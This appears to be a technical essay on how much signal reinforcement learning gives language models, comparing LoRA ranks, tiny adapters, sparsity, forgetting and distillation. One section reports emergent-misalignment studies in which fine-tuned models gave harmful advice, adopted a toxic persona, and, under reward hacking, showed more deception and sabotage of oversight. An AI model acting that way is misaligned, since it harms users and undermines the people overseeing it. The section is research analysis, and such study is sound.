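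Any such ratio also changes during training. If the noise scale for rollouts stayed at 150 million tokens, k would be 150,000 when the noise scale for text was 1,000 tokens, and 150 once it reached 1 million. A late pretraining token gives a much less reliable gradient direction than an early one, so matching it takes fewer rollout tokens. The noise scale for rollouts also changes as pass rates and response lengths change and the model approaches the best reward it can get.

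A proper comparison would start from one saved copy of a model. Researchers would compute raw gradients, before Adam rescales them, on documents the model hasn't seen and on fresh rollouts from the same weights. They would then apply the same two-batch formula to both sets of gradients. For GRPO, each group should count as one example, because its rollouts share a baseline, and each batch should cover many problems. The token count should include tokens from groups that gave no signal. Repeating this at several checkpoints, pass rates and rollout lengths would show how much k varies.

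Applying Merrill and colleagues' procedure to rollouts would take a manageable amount of compute. The procedure covers about 260,000 documents per checkpoint, or roughly a billion tokens, and the same number of 5,000-token rollouts would total 1.3 billion tokens.

This would still compare only how reliably each kind of training estimates its own update direction. Because the text gradient is meant to lower the loss on text rather than raise the reward, even a very reliable one may do little for the reward. To compare their usefulness for a particular task, researchers would also have to apply each kind of update to copies of the model and measure the change in pass rate on new problems.

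## How small a reinforcement learning update can be, and how much it changes

Bit counts and gradient noise describe the signal that goes into a model. Researchers can also limit how much the model can store. If training works just as well when only a few parameters can change, then what the model learned must fit in those parameters.

### Rank 1 against full training

LoRA leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant γ:

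W′ = W + γBA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column of 4,096 numbers and A is a single row of 4,096, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many. Every weight in W can still change, but each row of the change must be a multiple of A. At rank r, the adapter has r times as many numbers, and each row of the change can be any combination of the r rows of A. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect on the model until training begins.

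Thinking Machines ran supervised fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512 on two datasets, one of instructions and one of worked reasoning, and searched for the best learning rate at each rank. High ranks matched full fine-tuning. Low ranks matched it at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank. After that point they kept improving, but more slowly.

The company trained Llama-3.1-8B with policy-gradient reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. At rank 1, the model reached the same peak accuracy as with full training. With Qwen3-8B and a larger set of difficult problems, the learning curves at different ranks were almost identical to the curve for full training. The models also scored similarly on AIME, and their reasoning grew longer in the same way.

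A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, while the MATH run could supply at most 320,000 bits, so there are almost ten parameters per bit. The adapter could hold about 6 million bits at the rate of 2 bits per parameter found in earlier work that Thinking Machines cites. Loss on typical language-model datasets is around 1 bit per token, according to the post, so memorizing about 6 million tokens of text would fill the adapter. Filling it with verdicts, at one bit each, would take about 6 million rollouts, slightly more than the 5.3 million in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce that run, but did not try it.

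Memorizing a dataset takes more capacity than learning what is useful for other text, so these figures overestimate the capacity supervised learning needs. Thinking Machines treats the actual requirement as an open question.

*Structure Over Scale* found that raising the rank past a threshold under GRPO could make a model's performance collapse permanently at moderate batch sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical curves from Thinking Machines, although the two used different training settings. The collapse comes from having too many trainable parameters, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that very few are enough.

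### Thirteen parameters

Three million parameters is still far more than the bit count requires. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much lower with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which finds the input and output directions along which the matrix acts most strongly. TinyLoRA keeps the top two and combines them in fixed random ways:

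W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and the small matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. These are the accuracies they report:

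| Trainable parameters | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. The paper estimates that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The GRPO run made three passes over the problems with four rollouts for each, which produced 90,000 rollouts whose verdicts supplied up to one bit each. The final parameters can contain at most 208 of those 90,000 bits, or about 0.2%. (The researchers also chose the best of seven learning rates, which adds at most 2.8 bits.) So a run can get most of its benefit from a tiny fraction of the information in its rewards.

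This comparison is per parameter, and it doesn't show that a rollout token provides more training signal than a text token. The GRPO run used 90,000 fresh solutions, twelve times as many as there are problems, while supervised fine-tuning reused one solution per problem.

### Answer format and familiar problems

The gain from 76% to 91% may be much smaller than it looks. Another table in the same paper lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and at 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a different set of problems. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% from an earlier paper and don't explain why it differs from their 76% baseline. The table also gives 76.0% as the starting score of the smaller 3-billion-weight model, so the lower baseline could be that model's score, used by mistake.

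The gain could also come from answer format. The reward requires an exact match, so a model that solves a problem but presents the answer in an unexpected way gets 0. If the model could solve 88% of the problems from the start, 12 of the 15 points gained would come from learning to write answers in the form the grader accepts. A rule like "always put the final answer in a box" would fit easily into 26 bytes. On this reading, the supervised model's score of 83% was still below what it could already do.

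The results on harder problems are better evidence. Here Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO on 8,523 difficult problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K:

| Trainable parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1% | 50.1% |
| 252 (3B) or 196 (7B) | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| All | 48.0% | 55.2% |

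Training 13 parameters gave the larger model 66% of the gain from full training, while training 16 gave the smaller model only 29%. The scores with no training and with full training come from the earlier paper, so differences in grading could account for some of the gain. But full training still did better than training 13 parameters, so the 26 bytes in those parameters can't hold everything the model learns from full training.

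Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main experiments because Qwen's developers had included data in pretraining that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. I would therefore put more weight on the Llama figure, though 500 parameters still take up only a kilobyte.

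### Few bits, aimed at the task

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the kind of information in each training signal. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the rewards, which correlate only with the features of a solution that affect them. Over many fresh rollouts, the updates from those features add up, while the updates from other features tend to cancel. A worked example has no reward to mark which features matter, so supervised fine-tuning has to treat every token as equally worth learning and uses capacity on details that don't matter for getting the answer right.

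Suppose an adapter has room for only one of two changes. The first makes the model's wording more like that of the 200-token example solutions, which lowers the loss by 0.05 per token, or 10 per solution. The second raises the probability of the one decisive token from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the loss by ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 per solution. Supervised fine-tuning favours the first change because it lowers the loss 17 times as much. Reinforcement learning favours the second because it raises the pass rate from 50% to 90%, while the wording has no effect on the reward. An adapter with room for both changes would let supervised fine-tuning reach the same pass rate, which is consistent with the finding that supervised fine-tuning requires about a million parameters.

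The cancellation only happens on average, and it took about 1,000 rollouts in the task where one choice among 1,000 was decisive. Even when an update's few bits are relevant to the task, collecting them can take many tokens.

Morris and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. Their experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two methods differed both in who wrote the solutions and in how training used them. If irrelevant details are the problem, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions should also work with very few parameters, because their wording is already familiar to the model. They note that results might differ in that case, but they didn't test it. They also caution that all their evidence comes from mathematics.

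### Whether the ability was already there

A competing interpretation is that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has. When only 13 parameters are trained, this is almost certainly true of knowledge, because 26 bytes is too little to store arithmetic and English. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already know how to solve the problems and only need a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. This interpretation also fits the finding that larger models need fewer trainable parameters, since they have more abilities to bring out.

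*Echo Chamber* (2025) tested the idea on models whose pretraining data, chosen by the researchers, included mathematics solutions in several formats. During reinforcement learning, the models generally came to write mostly in one of those formats. With GRPO, one model switched from solutions in ordinary language to the format of the TinyGSM dataset, and its accuracy dropped briefly before recovering. Choosing one of three formats takes only 1.6 bits, but it can change nearly every token the model writes.

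The two explanations are compatible. Such a small update can be enough because the model already has the ability, and GRPO finds that update when supervised fine-tuning doesn't because the bits in its training signal are relevant to the task. If existing ability were the only explanation, training on example solutions should have worked just as well.

Saying that a behaviour was "already there" means little if the model would almost never have produced it. Picking out behaviour that occurs in one rollout in a million takes about 20 bits, and 208 bits could in principle pick out behaviour with a probability of about 10⁻⁶³. Reinforcement learning couldn't find such rare behaviour directly, because no rollout would contain it and there would be nothing to reward. But the probabilities change during training. Once a habit that appeared in 1% of rollouts becomes common, the model may start to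 produce others that depend on it. After a series of such steps, a long run could reach behaviour that the original model would practically never have produced.

### How many weights ordinary training changes

Most developers don't restrict training to 13 parameters, so a typical run can change more of the model than the smallest update that works. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the figure was 86%, even after more than 8,000 updates. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

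Even the sparser updates change far more than 13 parameters. In a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, GRPO training changed 31.5% of the weights, or more than 2 billion. The rank of the changes was over 99% of the maximum. Rank counts every independent direction, however slight the change along it, so this result is consistent with the success of rank 1. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of its entries and can still give a change of full rank.

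Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, one Adam update moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, 26 times too little to change its bfloat16 value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each update, yet about 99% had the same bfloat16 value afterwards. The training system keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes can add up over many updates until they change the bfloat16 value.

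When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. *The Path Not Taken* differs slightly, arguing that limited precision amplifies the sparsity but doesn't cause the underlying pattern. It found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid changing the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest directions.

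The training text also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of weights unchanged, while a preference-training method left about 7% unchanged when its examples were unlike the model's own writing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning updates become less sparse as training continues. The number of changed weights depends on the number format, the learning rate, the length of the run and the source of the text, so it is a poor measure of how much a model learned or lost.

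### What the model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues directly measured how much ability models lose in training. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, some with GRPO and some with supervised fine-tuning. They tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier performance on these benchmarks. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

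The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. The most thorough test used a small network that had to label each even handwritten digit with any even digit, and each odd one with any odd digit. In that test, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

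Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it trains on answers the model already gives. In the four-token example, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, suppose the first two tokens are correct. Keeping only correct samples raises their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is closest to the original, with a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Training on a supervised dataset that always uses the second token would lead to the same accuracy but a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20.

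Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized policy-gradient method ends at the solution closest to the starting model. Ordinary gradient steps would instead favour the more likely of the two correct tokens. Their theorem also measures closeness with the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the small network.

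The reward itself doesn't seem to protect the model from forgetting. In the digit task, supervised training on the closest fully correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training on text from a model that had been through reinforcement learning gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found less forgetting with GRPO, and with supervised fine-tuning on text from a GRPO model. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for 27% of the variation in forgetting.

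These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's abilities intact, but they provide much less evidence about its dispositions. A model could keep its scores on tests of general knowledge and programming while becoming more willing to deceive its users.

### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Emergent misalignment is when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 wrong answers, each set in a single area such as health, law or car maintenance. They gave each model 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

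The researchers got a similar effect from reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in one of four areas. The grader gave the model only a score, but the model also became misaligned on unrelated prompts. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training can draw on something the model already represents.

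Their study of GPT-4o's internal activity supports this. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many features, and trained it on part of the model's pretraining text. One of the 2.1 million features corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Identifying one feature among 2.1 million takes 21 bits, so the 208 bits of the 13-parameter update are far more than enough to describe this change. Adjusting a feature by hand isn't the same as training, but it shows that a change specified in very few bits can alter a model's behavior in many situations.

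The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the starting model. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, whereas safety training made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model. If the original model can already adopt a harmful character easily, doing so may be the smallest change that earns the reward.

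Developers don't normally reward bad advice, so their training may have milder effects. A more realistic danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

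The shift can also be easy to reverse. Two hundred harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in one model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust both the misalignment and its reversal are. Its experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and include a 2025 setup in which supervised fine-tuning of a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. Small updates can therefore have broad effects in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

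An update that carries few bits can still change a model's dispositions a lot. The number of bits limits how much new detail training can specify, but switching to a character the model already represents takes very little detail. The toxic character in GPT-4o also shows why it is hard to say how much of what a model learned from human text "survives". The model had learned about such characters from that text, and narrow training made it act like one. Tests of knowledge might show almost no loss, so finding out whether reinforcement learning has changed a model's behavior requires testing the behavior itself, including on prompts unrelated to the training.

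## Experiments that change how many tokens carry a signal

Experiments can study the signal per token more directly by still training the model on its own text but varying how many tokens are scored and how many tokens share each score. If the model learns much more from a token with its own score than from one that shares a score with thousands of others, giving tokens their own scores should speed up training or raise final accuracy.

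### Training on the model's own successes

The simplest change is to drop the wrong rollouts. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker picks the correct ones, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in them. Researchers call this rejection sampling or reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). STaR is a well-known early version.

This looks like next-token prediction, but Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, derive it as a policy gradient. The expected reward is the probability that a rollout is correct, and its gradient is the average over rollouts of

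(1 if correct, 0 if wrong) × (push from token 1 + push from token 2 + … + push from token T)

Training only on correct rollouts is REINFORCE with no baseline and a reward of 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for incorrect ones. The zero reward filters out incorrect rollouts by removing their contribution to the gradient, while the reward of 1 leaves the ordinary cross-entropy gradient on the correct ones.

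The match is exact only if the rollouts come from the current weights and each batch is used for only one update. STaR departs from this by restarting from the original pretrained model in every round, taking one most-probable answer per problem, and showing the model the answer to difficult problems.

As the bit count showed, all the outside information is in the choice of which rollouts to keep. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and each has 8,000 tokens, filtering leaves 32,000 token losses. Training on all 16 rollouts without checking them would give 128,000 token losses, but their gradients would be zero on average.

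In *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them without filtering. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, so a loss at every token can do harm without teaching the model anything. The company attributes this to the fact that a finite batch never matches the model's distribution exactly. The first updates therefore change the model slightly, and from then on it is training on text that no longer quite matches its own distribution.

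Filtering adds the missing information, but only experiments can show how the method compares with reinforcement learning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on competition and school mathematics, with 1,024 problems per round and four rollouts per problem. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks:

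| Method | What multiplies each token's push | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | the same, with corrections for old rollouts | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | +1 if correct, −1 if wrong | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | advantage from a value network | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | advantage relative to the group | 56.3% | 28.4% |

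When several updates use the same rollouts, RAFT++ follows PPO in reweighting tokens whose probability has changed since the model generated them, and in clipping that weight when the change is large. GRPO does both too, so RAFT++ is a fairer comparison with it than plain RAFT is. RAFT++ trails GRPO by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, so most of plain RAFT's deficit came from stale rollouts rather than from ignoring failures.

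RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, but GRPO overtook it after RAFT++ slowed down. RAFT++ slowed as its model's entropy fell, meaning that the model spread its probability over fewer continuations and so tried fewer different solutions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failed attempts helps mainly by keeping the model exploring.

The missing baseline explains at least part of this. Suppose two phrasings always lead to a correct answer and the model uses each half the time. Training on successes makes whichever phrasing the model samples more likely next time. These changes average zero at each step, but over many steps they accumulate at random until one phrasing has nearly all the probability. The updates are then too small to bring the other one back. With GRPO, every advantage in this case is zero, so the probabilities don't change. The problem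 gets worse as the model improves, because a baseline removes the most noise at high pass rates.

Noise also helps explain the Reinforce row. A reward of +1 or −1 doubles the signal, because the gap between success and failure is 2 instead of 1, but every rollout contributes noise, including the failures. Relative to the squared signal, the noise is lower than RAFT's at pass rates above 25% and higher below that. At a pass rate of 1%, it is 25 times RAFT's. As this would predict, Reinforce did better than RAFT on the stronger Qwen model and worse on the weaker LLaMA model, though benchmark accuracy is only a rough guide to pass rates in training.

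Xiong and colleagues also removed parts of the methods one at a time on the LLaMA model. Reinforce improved most when they dropped problems on which all four rollouts failed, and they attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to GRPO ignoring such problems. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their result for subtracting the group's average reward, which also sets the multiplier to zero when all four rollouts fail. That variant didn't improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point.

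A small change to the filter can also change how much weight each problem gets. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as keeping only the highest-ranked response to each problem. With four rollouts and a pass rate of 5%, at least one response is correct 19% of the time, so the problem gets about 3.7 times the weight it would have in a plain average over rollouts. Near a pass rate of 100%, the two methods give almost equal weights. Keeping one success per problem therefore moves the objective from the pass rate towards its logarithm, which makes the weighting more like pretraining's weighting of unlikely tokens but adds no information.

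### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation changes the density of the signal much more. The student model writes the rollout, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model scores each token. The version Thinking Machines used has four steps:

1. The student writes a rollout and records the probability it gave to each token it sampled.
2. The teacher reads the finished rollout in one parallel pass and records the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
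3. The advantage of each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update uses these advantages.

In the four-token example, with the same teacher as before, the advantages are:

| Sampled token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.29 |
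| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.69 |

Averaged over samples, the push on the logits is (−0.095, +0.010, +0.048, +0.036), close to the (−0.10, 0, +0.05, +0.05) the student would get by matching the teacher's whole distribution at once. On average, training lowers the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Even here, the second token carries no signal when the student samples it, because the two models give it the same probability.

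The method can train on unfinished rollouts because it needs no final reward and, in this version, a token's advantage doesn't depend on later tokens. One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treats it as only an arithmetic problem. The largest penalties from the teacher fall on tokens that begin the phrases leading the student to the wrong answer. The final answer itself gets almost no penalty because it is predictable from the text before it. An outcome reward would have penalized all of these tokens equally.

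Thinking Machines tested the value of the denser signal by first training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning. It then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the same base model, using the same kind of LoRA adapter for both runs. Reinforcement learning took 70 updates to reach its final performance, and distillation reached the same level in fewer than 10.

| Comparison | Saving | Basis |
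|---|---|---|
| Distillation against the reinforcement learning run that produced its teacher | 7 to 10 times fewer updates | measured |
| The same two runs | 50 to 100 times less compute | estimated, from shorter rollouts and smaller batches |
| Distillation against further supervised fine-tuning, to go from 60% to about 70% on AIME 2024 | 9 to 30 times less compute | measured run against an extrapolated one |
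| Distillation against reinforcement learning in the Qwen team's own report | 1,800 against 17,920 GPU hours | measured, on a different training setup |

The first two rows leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Someone who starts with only the base model has to do the whole reinforcement learning run first, and distillation then adds 1% to 2% to that compute. The experiment measures how quickly a model can learn a behaviour that another model already has. Thinking Machines also interprets the gap this way, arguing that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies, and that distillation skips the intermediate ones.

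Fine-tuning on 400,000 of a stronger model's solutions had brought the student to 60%. Thinking Machines extrapolated that about 2 million would bring it to 70%, but did not run that training. The saving in the third row is 9-fold if the solutions already exist and about 30-fold if the stronger model still has to generate them.

Running the teacher took about half of the compute counted for distillation. By the rule of thumb, the student needs two operations per weight to generate a token and six to learn from it. A teacher four times its size needs two operations per weight to read the token, which also comes to eight operations per student weight. The reported totals, 8.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher, fit this and imply about 1.3 billion rollout tokens. The company calculated the teacher's total for a model with 32 billion weights but used one with 8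 billion, which performed slightly better, so the real run took less compute. These totals again exclude the teacher's own training, as do the 1,800 GPU hours in the last row. In that row's experiment, distillation also produced the better model, which scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning.

If the two runs in the first comparison used about the same compute per token, one teacher-scored token contributed as much to training as 50 to 100 tokens that shared a reward. This is the closest we have to a direct measurement of how dense and sparse signals compare on the same model. The ratio is far below the thousands we would expect from counting bits when rollouts are thousands of tokens long.

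The company also distilled the same teacher using a single mathematics problem. The student generated 256 rollouts for it in each of 20 updates, or 5,120 in all, and approximately matched the teacher on AIME 2024. One problem with one known answer provides only a few bits of information about what is correct, so nearly everything the student gained came from the teacher's scores. The number of distinct problems is therefore a poor measure of how much outside information the student receives when a teacher scores its rollouts.

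The teacher can also be an earlier copy of the student. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company-question score to 41%. The dense signal restored behaviour that next-token prediction had weakened, so the order of training mattered as well as the number of tokens.

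### A model that has seen the solution

A developer without a stronger teacher can use the model itself as the teacher by giving it the answer. Zhao and colleagues call this on-policy self-distillation. The student generates a rollout from a prompt that contains only the problem. The teacher is the same model with its original weights, but its prompt also contains a worked solution. The teacher computes next-token predictions along the student's rollout without generating its own, and training moves the student's predictions at each token towards the teacher's.

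They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same worked solutions and with GRPO on the same problems, averaging over four competition benchmarks:

| Model | No further training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 30.0% |

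Of the experiments here, the comparison with supervised fine-tuning best isolates the effect of whose text is used for training. Both methods have a signal at every token and get their outside information from the same solutions, but self-distillation applies the signal to text the student wrote. It did better on all three models, but the gains are small, and each figure is the best of up to 15 checkpoints per benchmark, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

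Zhao and colleagues also report that self-distillation on the 4-billion-weight model matched GRPO with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. Self-distillation rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,000 for GRPO. The count of generated tokens omits the solutions that the teacher reads and the work of writing them, while GRPO needs only the final answers. The self-distillation run also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's.

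Matching the whole distribution worked slightly better than scoring only the sampled tokens. The chance of solving a problem in at least one of eight attempts was 84.1% with the whole distribution and 82.1% with sampled tokens on one benchmark, and 60.0% and 57.3% on another. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so each difference is less than one problem.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, later applied the method to five models that write long reasoning before they answer. All five scored lower on average over three competitions. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, for the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%, for a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same result.

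A control experiment shows that the solution in the teacher's prompt caused much of the damage. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught the 1.7-billion-parameter one without seeing solutions, the student improved from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher saw the solutions, the student fell to 35.0%. The runs differed only in the content of the signal, since both students wrote their own rollouts and got a signal at every token.

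Kaur and colleagues trace this to moments when the student reconsiders. Suppose the student writes "Wait" where it gave that token a probability of 0.20. A teacher that is also working out the problem might give it 0.30, for an advantage of +0.41. A teacher that has seen the solution has little need to reconsider and might give the token 0.05, for an advantage of −1.39. The measured advantages of tokens such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" were positive with an ordinary teacher and negative with one that had seen the solution. The trained students used fewer such words, even after accounting for their shorter answers.

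The harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, but with 32,000 to 38,000 tokens they no longer benefited from the extra length. The harm was smaller when the teacher saw only the final answer. It was also smaller when the models trained on rollouts written with thinking mode off, which left Qwen3-4B at 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues saw gains, since they accidentally omitted Qwen3's thinking format from their students' prompts.

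*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that what the teacher sees also affects how long the student's reasoning becomes. When the teacher's context included the student's own thinking, the student's reasoning grew longer over training and accuracy was highest. Removing that thinking shrank the reasoning towards zero length, and replacing the student's attempt with an expert's demonstration strengthened the effect. More signal per token therefore helps only if the scores reward what the student needs when it can't see the solution.

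### When extra tokens repeat the same lesson

The gap between a ratio in the thousands and one of 50 to 100 suggests that many teacher-scored tokens carry the same signal. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (Yao, Dou and Liu, 2026) tested this directly. The student was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, and the teacher for mathematics was a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning.

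Their first experiment used one problem, finding the sum of 1/(2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all non-negative integers a, b and c whose total is even. The student had solved it in half of its attempts before training. They sampled 64 rollouts, froze them, and trained copies of the student on the first 128, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 7,168 tokens of each. Average accuracy on two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, hardly improved beyond 1,024 tokens. The loss fell quickly in every run, so the runs on more tokens hadn't simply stopped too soon.

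Such a plateau could occur because late tokens carry little signal or because their signal repeats that of the early tokens. To find out which, Yao and colleagues took the rollouts with at least 4,096 tokens and divided the first 4,096 into four blocks of 1,024. They trained a separate copy of the student on each block and measured how far the gap between student and teacher closed on all four. The gap is the average absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the rollout tokens.

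| Block used for training | Gap closed on block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Competition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| 2 | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% | 52.6% |

The student learned the last block as well as the first, so late tokens also carry a useful signal. But training on any one block also closed 46.5% to 70.4% of the gap on blocks that carried no signal. Adding a second block to the first therefore uses 1,024 more tokens per rollout to close what remains of the gap on the second block, roughly a third. The differences in competition accuracy are too small to rank the blocks with confidence, because the tests have few problems and the student made four attempts at each.

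Some overlap is unsurprising because all of these rollouts answer the same problem, but a measurement on many problems suggests that the overlap is more general. Yao and colleagues took one rollout per problem, split the first 4,096 tokens into 32 blocks of 128, and computed the average gradient for each block before any training. They compared the directions of these gradients by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine between two blocks was 0.53 for mathematics and 0.68 for programming, and no pair was below 0.17.

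If the gradients of all 32 mathematics blocks had equal length and every pair were equally similar, the gradient of a single 128-token block would have a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the gradient of all 4,096 tokens, so one thirty-second of the text would give most of the direction. In REINFORCE on a long rollout, by contrast, the gradient contributions from irrelevant tokens are unrelated to one another and add up to noise.

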